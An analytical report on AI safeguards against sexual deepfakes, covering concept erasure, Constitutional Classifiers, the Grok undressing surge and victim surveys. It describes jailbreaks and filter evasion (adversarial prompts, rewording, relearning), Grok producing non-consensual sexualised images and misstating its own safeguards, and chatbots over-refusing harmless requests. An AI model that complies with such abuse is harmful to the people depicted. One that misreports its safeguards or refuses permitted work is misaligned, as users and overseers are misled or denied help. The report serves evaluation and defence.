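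Measured success rates depend heavily on who or what judges the pictures. *ActErase* (2026) reports an average success rate of 59% against ESD over four prompt attacks, while Xiang and colleagues' results for the same four attacks average about 7%. The two studies may have used different variants of ESD, but the detector is a likely cause of the gap. *ActErase* used NudeNet, which Xiang and colleagues replaced because it often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that NudeNet missed most of the explicit images from DALL-E 3. In both *ActErase* and Xiang and colleagues' study, attacks succeeded far less often against STEREO than against ESD, with an average of about 1% or less, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

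Researchers disagree about how hard nudity is to erase. Zhang and colleagues consider pornography easier to erase than copyrighted characters, because explicit images look relatively alike. *AEGIS* (2026), which compares nudity with Van Gogh's style and with churches, describes nudity as hard for existing methods to erase. Both can be right if nudity is a narrower target than copyrighted characters but broader than a single painter's style.

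Most of these experiments use a generator from 2022, and the results may not carry over to other designs. *SACE* (2026) tested older erasure methods on Infinity, which is an autoregressive image model rather than a diffusion model. Before erasure, a set of adversarial prompts succeeded 67.4% of the time. The ESD variant that Gandikota and colleagues recommended for nudity left that rate unchanged, while the variant that edits the prompt-reading layers lowered it to 45.3%.

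### Removed, or only harder to reach?

A model that no longer draws something on request may have lost the ability, or it may only have stopped responding to the usual words. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tried to distinguish these cases using ten kinds of object and three art styles. When they optimised the input to bring an erased concept back, a classifier recognised the concept in 71% of images from UCE, a method that edits weights by formula, and 32% from the ESD variant meant for erasing nudity, but only 6% from STEREO.

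STEREO looked less thorough in another test, in which Lu and colleagues had the original model begin a picture of the erased concept and the edited model finish it. When the original model ran the first ten of the 50 steps, the model edited with STEREO completed a recognisable picture 21% of the time. This suggests that the edited model kept some of its ability to produce the concept. The test is a diagnostic rather than a realistic threat, because someone who has the original model doesn't need to attack the edited one.

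STEREO's adversarial training blocked nearly all ways of getting nudity through the prompt but left the model's ability to draw it largely intact. The best evidence is the text-free probe in the table above, which works from images instead of searching for words. It recovered nudity from STEREO 47.5% of the time, at least as often as from the model without any erasure. Refusal training has a similar effect on language models, which mostly keep the ability to write what they decline to write.

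Xiang and colleagues designed VisualErase to remove a model's ability to generate nudity. They prepared 109 pairs of images, each a nude image and the same image with clothing added. The model is given a noisy version of the nude image and trained, both with and without the prompt, to predict the noise whose removal would leave the clothed one. A test on Van Gogh's style suggests that training without the prompt matters. The text-free probe recovered the style 66% of the time after training only with the prompt, but 2% of the time after training only without it. After full training on nudity, the probe recovered nothing explicit, and the model sometimes produced clothes and sometimes a blur.

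That zero warrants some caution because members of the same team had designed the probe and knew what it would test for, although they did not train on its results. All seven attacks also predate VisualErase. Some of them adapt to the target model, but an attacker who had studied the method might find a route that none of them uses.

Methods that erase a concept thoroughly have tended to damage unrelated images. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a classifier recognised unrelated objects and styles in 75% of images from UCE but only 53% from STEREO. This trade-off may not be inevitable. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports a method that scored 81% on unrelated concepts. Even when the original model had begun the image, the erased object or style was recognisable only 9% of the time.

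### Classifiers on input and output

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most thoroughly tested classifiers used to guard a text model. Anthropic built them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering sexual content, but they show what a developer can achieve with a lot of effort.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and replies for every item. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, and train one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. To change what the system blocks, they edit the list and train again. The permitted items keep the classifiers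 from refusing too much. A list for sexual content might permit contraception advice and prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery.

The output classifier updates its score after every token and can stop a reply partway through. This compensates for a weakness in refusal training, which Qi and colleagues found mainly affects a reply's first few words.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version. It stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts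 in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power required by 23.7%. Anthropic later acknowledged that a participant in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The first system judged prompts and replies separately, so attackers could hide a meaning that was clear only when the two were read together. The new one reads each reply in the context of the conversation. That would also help with sexual content, much of which is acceptable in some contexts but not in others.

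To save computing time, the new system first runs a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests.

Attackers found one serious vulnerability in this system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and if they occurred independently, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but a single case is weak evidence of how much more.

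Other attackers have had more success with systems of this kind. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report an automated attack that evades the strongest safeguards companies have deployed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the expert effort needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

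Davies, who works at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that getting past safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with about ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies credits the gains to investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. Safeguards on sexual content are therefore unlikely to be as strong as those on weapons questions unless a company puts comparable effort into them.

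Tests of defences against sexual content would also need a stricter standard of success, because a person who wants one sexual image of a colleague needs to succeed only once. Cunningham and colleagues count a vulnerability as serious if it yields detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, since building a weapon requires many correct steps.

### What layers and rare violations do to the numbers

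Suppose two layers each miss 10% of prohibited requests. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they fail on the same requests, the second layer adds nothing and together they still miss 10%. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ m(1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each layer and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With m at 10% and a modest ρ of 0.3, the two layers together miss 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent errors.

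Zhang and colleagues' four filters, two for prompts and two for images, failed together far more often than independent filters would. Cunningham and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to combine an internal probe with an external classifier. Their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, even though all had learned from the same kind of examples, and the combination stopped more attacks than two classifiers did. A developer therefore gains more from adding a layer that examines something different than from adding another of the same kind.

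False refusals also accumulate across layers. If each of two layers independently blocks 1% of permitted requests, together they block almost 2%. Anthropic's two-stage design avoids much of this because its first stage only flags requests for the second to examine more closely. But any prohibited request that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

Even an accurate classifier can block more permitted requests than prohibited ones if violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests break the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would block 950 prohibited requests and 9,990 permitted ones, so fewer than one in eleven blocked requests would break a rule. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.05% would reduce the permitted requests blocked to about 500, if the classifier still caught as many violations. Such a low rate is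 harder to achieve for sexual content than for weapons, because ordinary users often ask about love, bodies and health but seldom ask about nerve agents.

### Who bears the false refusals

Measured rates of false refusal vary widely. Jin and colleagues' prompt filters blocked between 0.1% and 55% of harmless image prompts from real users. In Lai's test of chatbots, Claude declined even to plan a romantic date. The average rate across all users can also be low while a few users are wrongly refused often.

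In an invented example, 2% of permitted requests concern sex education, and a classifier wrongly flags 30% of those but only 0.4% of the rest. Its overall false-flag rate is about 1%, the same as in the calculation above. Most people would almost never notice the errors, but a sex educator would encounter them often. If half the requests to a health service such as SnehAI faced the 30% rate, the classifier would block about 15% of its users' requests.

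Cunningham and colleagues saw errors cluster in this way in their own field. Their probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a much larger classifier but flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The people affected by false positives from weapons classifiers are therefore chemists and biologists. For sexual content, they are likely to be people whose ordinary work or life involves material close to what is prohibited.

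LGBTQ users face a further risk from training data. If words such as "gay" or "trans" appear in a classifier's examples mostly alongside pornography, the classifier can learn to treat those words as signs of sexual content. It may then flag a non-sexual story about a gay couple but pass the same story about a straight couple. These errors would barely change the overall rate of wrongly flagged requests, so a developer has to look for them by testing pairs of requests that differ only in whether the people described are LGBTQ.

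Some of the refusals that inconvenience writers of adult fiction are errors, and others follow from policy. If a developer forbids erotica, refusing to write an explicit chapter follows that policy and is not a false refusal. Refusing to write a kiss, or to edit a chapter about the aftermath of an assault, may well be a false refusal.

Refusal rates don't capture the harm concept erasure does to artists, because it makes pictures worse without refusing anything. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) notes that erasing "nudity" lowers the quality of images of "woman" and "person". *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) found that many methods suppressed so much that a request for a photo of a person produced an image with no person in it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some of the most robust trained methods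 substantially degraded unrelated pictures, while editing methods that need less compute were often unreliable under attack. An illustrator who gets a distorted figure isn't told that a safeguard caused it, and so has nothing to appeal.

### Checks for real people in editing tools

A safeguard against nudification has to take into account whether the picture shows a real person. One approach is to recognise particular people, but this works only for people the system can already identify, and even then it makes mistakes. Xiang and colleagues used a celebrity detector that identified Taylor Swift in eight pictures that, on inspection, bore no recognisable resemblance to her.

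Developers can also erase a celebrity's likeness from a model's weights. STEREO blocked Swift's face in all six text-based attacks, but the text-free probe recovered it 94% of the time after erasure with STEREO and 6% of the time after erasure with VisualErase. Neither method would do much to protect a private person whose photograph a user uploads, because the likeness comes from the photograph and not from the weights.

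A developer can instead treat every realistic person as real and refuse to undress anyone. This needs no face recognition, but the developer still has to decide what counts as undressing. *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Guardian gave several chatbots a picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove her dress but did remove the hijab. Gemini first refused to uncover her hair, citing consent, but did so after the reporter reworded the request. ChatGPT replied that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas a hijab is a head covering. It later acknowledged that showing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can be a meaningful violation of her privacy or religious practice.

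The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so nobody's consent was at stake. The refusals suggest that ChatGPT and Grok applied a rule about exposed skin without establishing whether she was real. Such a rule protects private people as well as celebrities, but it misses exposure that involves little skin. It can also let some revealing edits through. Grok refused to remove the dress but offered a "less explicit version" that might replace it with underwear, nine months after xAI had announced its block on editing real people into revealing clothing. These were a handful of requests, so they illustrate which edits the systems would refuse but don't show how often the checks fail.

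### What a defence can do once the weights are public

Safeguards outside a model protect only the copy that the provider runs, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but Gandikota and colleagues note that it was easy to disable. The same limit applies to steering during generation, Anthropic's probe and any check for real people. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

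Defences built into a model's weights remain when someone downloads the model, but that person can remove them by retraining it. *TEA* (2026), which presents an erasure method, considers only attackers who change the model's inputs. It leaves out relearning, in which someone trains the model on a small amount of data to restore the erased concept. Xiang and colleagues did not test relearning either, so their result of zero does not show that VisualErase would withstand it. Erasure also does not affect copies of the original model that people already have.

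Defences in the weights are still useful. They reduce the nudity that ordinary users get without asking, as the fall from 796 images to 134 shows. A business that builds a product on the model starts from a safer base, even if it adds no filter. Anyone who wants explicit images has to find a working attack or retrain the model, which takes skill, hardware and suitable pictures. Removing explicit images before training may hold up better than erasing the concept afterwards, because anyone retraining the model then has to teach it something it never learned, rather than restore what was suppressed.

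This obstacle shrinks once one capable person retrains a model and publishes it, because everyone else can then download it. Prevention therefore depends largely on the websites that host models and the tools built on them. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that seven of them produced a fake nude in response to a basic request. People use these tools on the platform itself, so a filter there would still apply to them, though not to someone running the same model at home.

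## What Grok produced at scale in 2025 and 2026

Experiments use prompts that researchers choose, so they don't measure what users ask for once a system is on the market. The best evidence of what users ask for comes from Grok, because its account on the social network X answers users and posts its pictures in public. Grok also runs as a chat window inside X and as a separate app and website. Other people can see what a user makes in those versions only if the user shares a link, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

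### From the edit button to the restrictions

From about April 2025, users could ask the Grok account to edit pictures. In July xAI, which then ran Grok, gave it a new image model better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's own website, where they could download the result or post it on X.

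xAI told the Canadian regulator that it learned on 28 December that people were making non-consensual sexual images with Grok. Three days later Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, found that the Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase. Users flooded the account with requests to undress people in real photographs, mostly women, or to put them in bikinis.

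Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from the Grok account in early January admitted "lapses in safeguards". On 9 January (8 January according to the Times), X limited the account's image generation to paying users, saying it aimed to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective".

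The limit could reduce the number of images without changing what Grok would draw. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate, the account would still have posted more than 100,000 images a day.

On 14 January X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that in the following week Grok's X account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website. By then Indonesia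 and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in several other countries had begun investigations.

### Three estimates

Three groups estimated how much of the output from Grok's account was sexual. At AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) had a Google model describe 20,000 images for *Grok Unleashed*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published its estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Conger and colleagues used one model to find women in the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual.

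| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 20,000, drawn at random | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women |
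| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |

Much of the difference comes from whom the groups counted. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images (0.53 × 0.81), close to the Times' 41%. Applying the same 81% to the Center's estimate gives about 2.4 million sexualised images of women, still well above 1.8 million.

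Different definitions probably account for most of the remaining difference between the estimates. The Center's definition counts a woman in an ordinary swimsuit as sexualised, whatever she is doing. The Times' classifier may well not flag such a picture. It is apparently OpenAI's moderation service, which the article links to. Conger and colleagues also describe their estimate as conservative. The estimates cover different periods too, and Bouchaud's ended just as the surge began.

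None of the three figures is a count of non-consensual intimate imagery. The Center didn't see the prompts or the original photographs, and it acknowledges that it can't tell how many of the people shown had consented. Its figure of 3 million can include images of invented people, users' edits of their own pictures, and photographs that were already sexualised before Grok changed them.

### How precise the estimates are

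A random sample of 20,000 is large enough to measure a common kind of image very precisely. If a share *p* of *n* sampled images is sexualised, the 95% margin of sampling error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The Center's tool classified 12,995 images as sexualised, so *p* is 0.65 and the margin is about 0.7 percentage points. For 4.6 million images, that margin is roughly 30,000 images either way.

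The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images. For rare events, the 95% margin of error on a count is about 1.96 times its square root, so the margin here is about 20 images, or a fifth of the count. The Center estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children, but from sampling error alone the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

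Classification errors add to both uncertainties, and a larger sample would not reduce them. The Center gives its tool an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The true share is the flagged share times precision, divided by recall. If precision and recall are equal, false alarms and misses cancel out and the 65% is right. But an F1 of 95% is also possible with perfect recall and a precision of 90.5%, which would make the true share 59%, or 72% with the two values reversed. That is a range of 2.7 million to 3.3 million images, about ten times as wide as the range from sampling error.

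An AI-assisted search found possible images of children, and people reviewed them and kept those in which the person was clearly under 18. This review removes many false positives but can't recover images that the search missed. Bouchaud's figure of 2% for people who appear to be 18 or younger isn't comparable because it includes children in ordinary clothes. When Bouchaud checked those images by hand, 30 of the 20,000 showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

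### What people asked for

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. About 95% of all the mentions were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. Many people were therefore probably editing someone else's photograph, though the figures cover every kind of question to Grok, and the author of a post isn't always the person in its picture.

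Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined both what users requested and what Grok produced. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had introduced its restrictions. In 50,041 of these, Grok produced an image that the researchers could still retrieve. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 in which a user appeared to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received it. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

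In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the rate to 2.94%. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that wording is only a rough guide to consent, because someone may have permission to edit a friend's photograph or may falsely claim to be the person in it. They also couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

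This 3% and the Center's 65% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the restrictions removed nearly all the abuse. The Center counted pictures by how they looked, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where someone had asked for intimate imagery of a real person. Their sample also leaves out conversations in which Grok produced no image, so it can't be used to estimate how often Grok refused such requests.

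Most requests were for changes to an ordinary picture. Sixty per cent were for more revealing clothing, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 42% for the removal of clothing or more nudity. In three quarters of the conversations, users combined two or more kinds of change. In some, the user supplied one picture of a person and another of a costume. A filter for explicit words or nudity will miss many such edits.

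Fontana and colleagues classified about 81% of the targets as feminine-presenting. They classified 23% as private individuals, but this figure is much less reliable because the model that assigned people's public roles was right only 52% of the time.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of all cases. If X had suspended each user after their first case in the sample, 687 cases (45%) would not have happened, assuming nobody opened a new account. The real reduction could have been larger, because the sample contains only some of each user's requests.

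### Checks after the restrictions

AI Forensics measured the Grok account again on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of its images, down from 53%. Because both measurements use the same definition, they are the best evidence that the account's output changed. The cause is less certain, because X had limited the feature to paying users a few days earlier and announced its technical block only on 14 January. Either the company had switched on some safeguards before announcing them, or the remaining users were asking for different images.

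On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations from Grok's own website and app and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it depicted political figures. Grok could therefore still make such material there, but the sample does not establish how often people used it to do so, because conversations that outsiders can see may differ from those that users keep private. xAI's rules also allowed sexual pictures of invented adults.

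When Euronews asked xAI about the findings, the company sent an automated reply, "legacy media lies", according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). Grok refused Euronews' request for a sexual image and replied that users could no longer reliably generate such pictures. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence of how they work, because it is generated text like any other.

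Reuters published a more controlled test in February 2026, which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, telling it that the people pictured had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of the 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

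In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. The samples are too small to establish that the 14-point drop from the first round was a real improvement, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 points. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 failed attempts across both rounds. The other outcomes included error messages, no response and pictures of other people. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test does not measure how Grok would have handled those requests. xAI again replied that the media were lying, and it did not answer detailed questions.

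These prompts come close to the test of a model's values described earlier, because nobody had deceived Grok about consent. But this doesn't show that a model understood the objection and dismissed it. If a language model rewrote the request first, the image generator may never have received the sentence about consent.

In June 2026 WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised, non-consensual images and videos of well-known women, according to IBTimes UK. Some were photorealistic and others obviously synthetic. X and xAI did not respond to WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from both sites. In April, after a similar NBC report, X's safety team had said that it prohibits users from "using our tools to undress real people".

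Researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users on forums for sexual deepfakes were complaining about stricter moderation. WIRED also tried the problematic prompts on other products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini rejected one and produced an image for another.

### How much of this was jailbreaking?

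xAI and AI Forensics disagree about whether users had to get around any safeguards. xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had purposely circumvented its safeguards with words that seemed innocuous. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. Both can be true of different requests. A smaller audit by Lefkowitz, which Fontana and colleagues describe, analysed 43 incidents and did find substitute terms that users had employed to evade safeguards.

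Nobody has published a count of how many images required such evasion, but most of the evidence suggests that few did. Bouchaud found that the most common words in the requests referred openly to clothing and its removal. The Reuters reporters disclosed the facts that should have led to a refusal, and still succeeded four times in five in their first round. White Circle, by comparison, needed an automated search to get prohibited images from OpenAI's and Google's generators, and at most 13% of its prompts succeeded. Training Grok to resist jailbreaks would have done little about plain requests that it already fulfilled.

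Jailbreaking probably became more important as the filters improved. WIRED found that by June, users of Grok's website often used indirect descriptions instead of explicit terms. The rewriting attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiments got past filters the same way.

Grok's technical abilities don't explain the surge either, because the account had been able to edit photographs for about eight months before its output rose 14-fold. The Center attributes the surge to the new button and dates it to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the feature. But the button sent users to Grok's website, and the Times counted only images that the Grok account had posted. Much of the increase therefore seems to have come from people asking the account in replies, as they already could, after Musk's posts and the publicity around the feature drew them to it.

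Fontana and colleagues explain that this route suited abuse well because it required fewer steps. Someone who wanted a fake nude used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X the photograph was often already there, and a single public reply both made the new picture and published it, frequently under the post of the person it showed. A safeguard that checks only the finished image therefore has little time to act, and any mistake is public at once. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

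For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The two totals are not equivalent, because videos take more work than pictures and not all of Grok's sexualised images were non-consensual. But even if only one in twenty of the 1.8 million images reported by the Times had been non-consensual, Grok would have produced about 90,000 non-consensual images in nine days.

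Commercial pressure may have influenced the design. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that some former xAI employees said they had begun to think the company was willing to produce whatever content might attract and keep users. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. The announcement didn't mention the images, and the timing doesn't prove that they caused the record.

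### Private use and other products

All the large counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. The Canadian regulator asked xAI how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok's separate app and website had generated, and xAI replied that it had no reliable way to tell. If the restrictions on X moved some users to the website, the public counts would fall even if total abuse stayed the same.

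The counts also measure images or conversations rather than people, so three million images could depict a very large number of victims or a smaller number whom users targeted repeatedly. They omit deleted posts, copies shared elsewhere and images that users saved without posting.

Comparisons with other companies use small sets of prompts. Reuters and WIRED showed that several competitors refused requests that Grok fulfilled, which is good evidence that their safeguards differed at the time. These tests are little help in estimating how much non-consensual imagery people make with the competitors' products, because people use them mostly in private and no outsider can draw a random sample of the results. The same is true of open-weight models on home computers, where even the developer has no record of what people make.

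## What surveys and interviews say about being sexualised without consent

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest survey on how many people have been sexualised without their consent and how it affected them. The polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults online in May and June 2023, with at least 1,600 in each of ten countries.

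### How many people report it

Across the ten countries, 2.2% of respondents reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of them since they turned 18. 1.2% said someone had made such a video, 1.3% said someone had shared one, and 1.2% said someone had threatened to share one. Australia had the highest overall rate, at 3.7%, followed by South Korea and Mexico at about 3%.

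The 2.2% figure counts only people who reported a deepfake video. Umbach and colleagues first asked about digitally altered intimate images of any kind, then asked people who had experienced this whether the material included a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. The figure therefore excludes anyone depicted only in a faked photograph, which is what nudification usually produces, and anyone unsure whether a video was a deepfake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2.2% as the share of people of whom someone had generated such images, but that share was 1.2%, and the rest of the 2.2% reported only sharing or threats.

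Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne, who co-wrote that survey, later led another of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, the UK and the US, using a wider definition. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% had experienced at least one form of abuse since turning 18. The survey counted people if someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared an AI-generated one, or had threatened to release one. In Australia the rate was 7.7%, about double the 2023 figure. Some of that increase may be real, since the tools became much easier to use, but some may be because the new survey also counted still pictures.

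Google helped pay for the RMIT survey, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026), and Umbach works for Google. Nothing in the results obviously favours the company, but independent replication would be welcome because Google makes one of the image generators that people might misuse.

Careless answers distort surveys of rare experiences, just as false alarms distort a classifier's results when violations are rare. If 1% of people have had the experience and 1% of everyone else ticks "yes" by mistake or as a joke, about half of the apparent victims are not victims. YouGov removed bots and people who rushed through the questions, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Surveys also miss some victims, who decline to answer or don't know that an image of them exists.

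These rates also combine jailbroken mainstream products, dedicated nudification services and open-weight models run at home, with no way to separate them. The 2023 survey predates Grok's image editing by almost two years, so none of its cases came from there. The person shown often can't tell which tool was used, so it would make more sense to ask the people who make the images, and there are enough of them to ask. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% of what appears to be the same sample as the RMIT survey, or more than 200 people, admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes.

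For under-18s, the best national figure comes from Australia. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on the website of Australian politician Kate Chaney, reports that at least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. Including friends makes this figure much higher than the individual rate. If each respondent had five close friends and knew of any such victimisation among them, and if each person's experience were independent, an individual rate of about 0.7% would produce the one-in-25 figure.

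Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports that nearly one in five of 1,314 US teenagers surveyed had made sexualised AI imagery or knew someone who had. The share who had made it themselves could again be far lower, because several pupils at one school may know the same person.

### Why surveys find more men and websites more women

In both adult surveys, men report this abuse about twice as often as women, but the people shown in material researchers find online are overwhelmingly women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined more than 2,000 downloadable models built to depict particular people and found that 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users without many followers.

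Politicians allow a better comparison between men and women, because researchers can start from a complete list of people instead of from whatever is online. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. After adjustment for age, prominence, political leaning and other factors, women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected.

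| Who was counted | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adults reporting that someone made a deepfake video of them (ten countries, 2023) | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Adults reporting any AI-generated image abuse (three countries, published 2026) | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| National parliamentarians linked to deepfake pornography (EU, 2026) | 7% | 0.2% |

"Associated with" is a broad term, however. In a second audit, *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found matches for 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament, and four men. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated image still online, or about 3% of the women. Another 22 members appeared on pages with their portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. Many of the remaining matches were search results whose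 content had been removed or may never have existed.

Even on the strictest count, the politicians affected were women, so the surveys still need explaining. One likely explanation is extortion. Someone who makes a fake to demand money has to tell the target about it and may never post it, whereas someone who makes one for private sexual gratification has no reason to tell anyone. Zheng reports in *One in seven adults* that 14.5% of adults in a related study by Henry and Umbach had experienced threats to share intimate images, men more often than women.

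Surveys miss victims who don't know that a fake was made of them, and an invented example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 women have had a fake made of them, mostly for private use, and that five of the 50 have found out. Suppose also that ten of 1,000 men have had a fake made of them, all by extortionists who told them. A survey would find ten male victims and five female ones, although women were targeted five times as often.

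Umbach and colleagues also suggest extortion as a reason for the gap, and add that the actresses and musicians who appear in so many deepfakes rarely answer surveys. Men were also almost twice as likely as women to call themselves quite familiar with deepfake pornography, which might make them quicker to recognise a fake. Nobody has tested how much each factor contributes, and the 2023 survey had no question about why people had made the deepfakes. Careless answers could also explain part of the gap if men give more of them.

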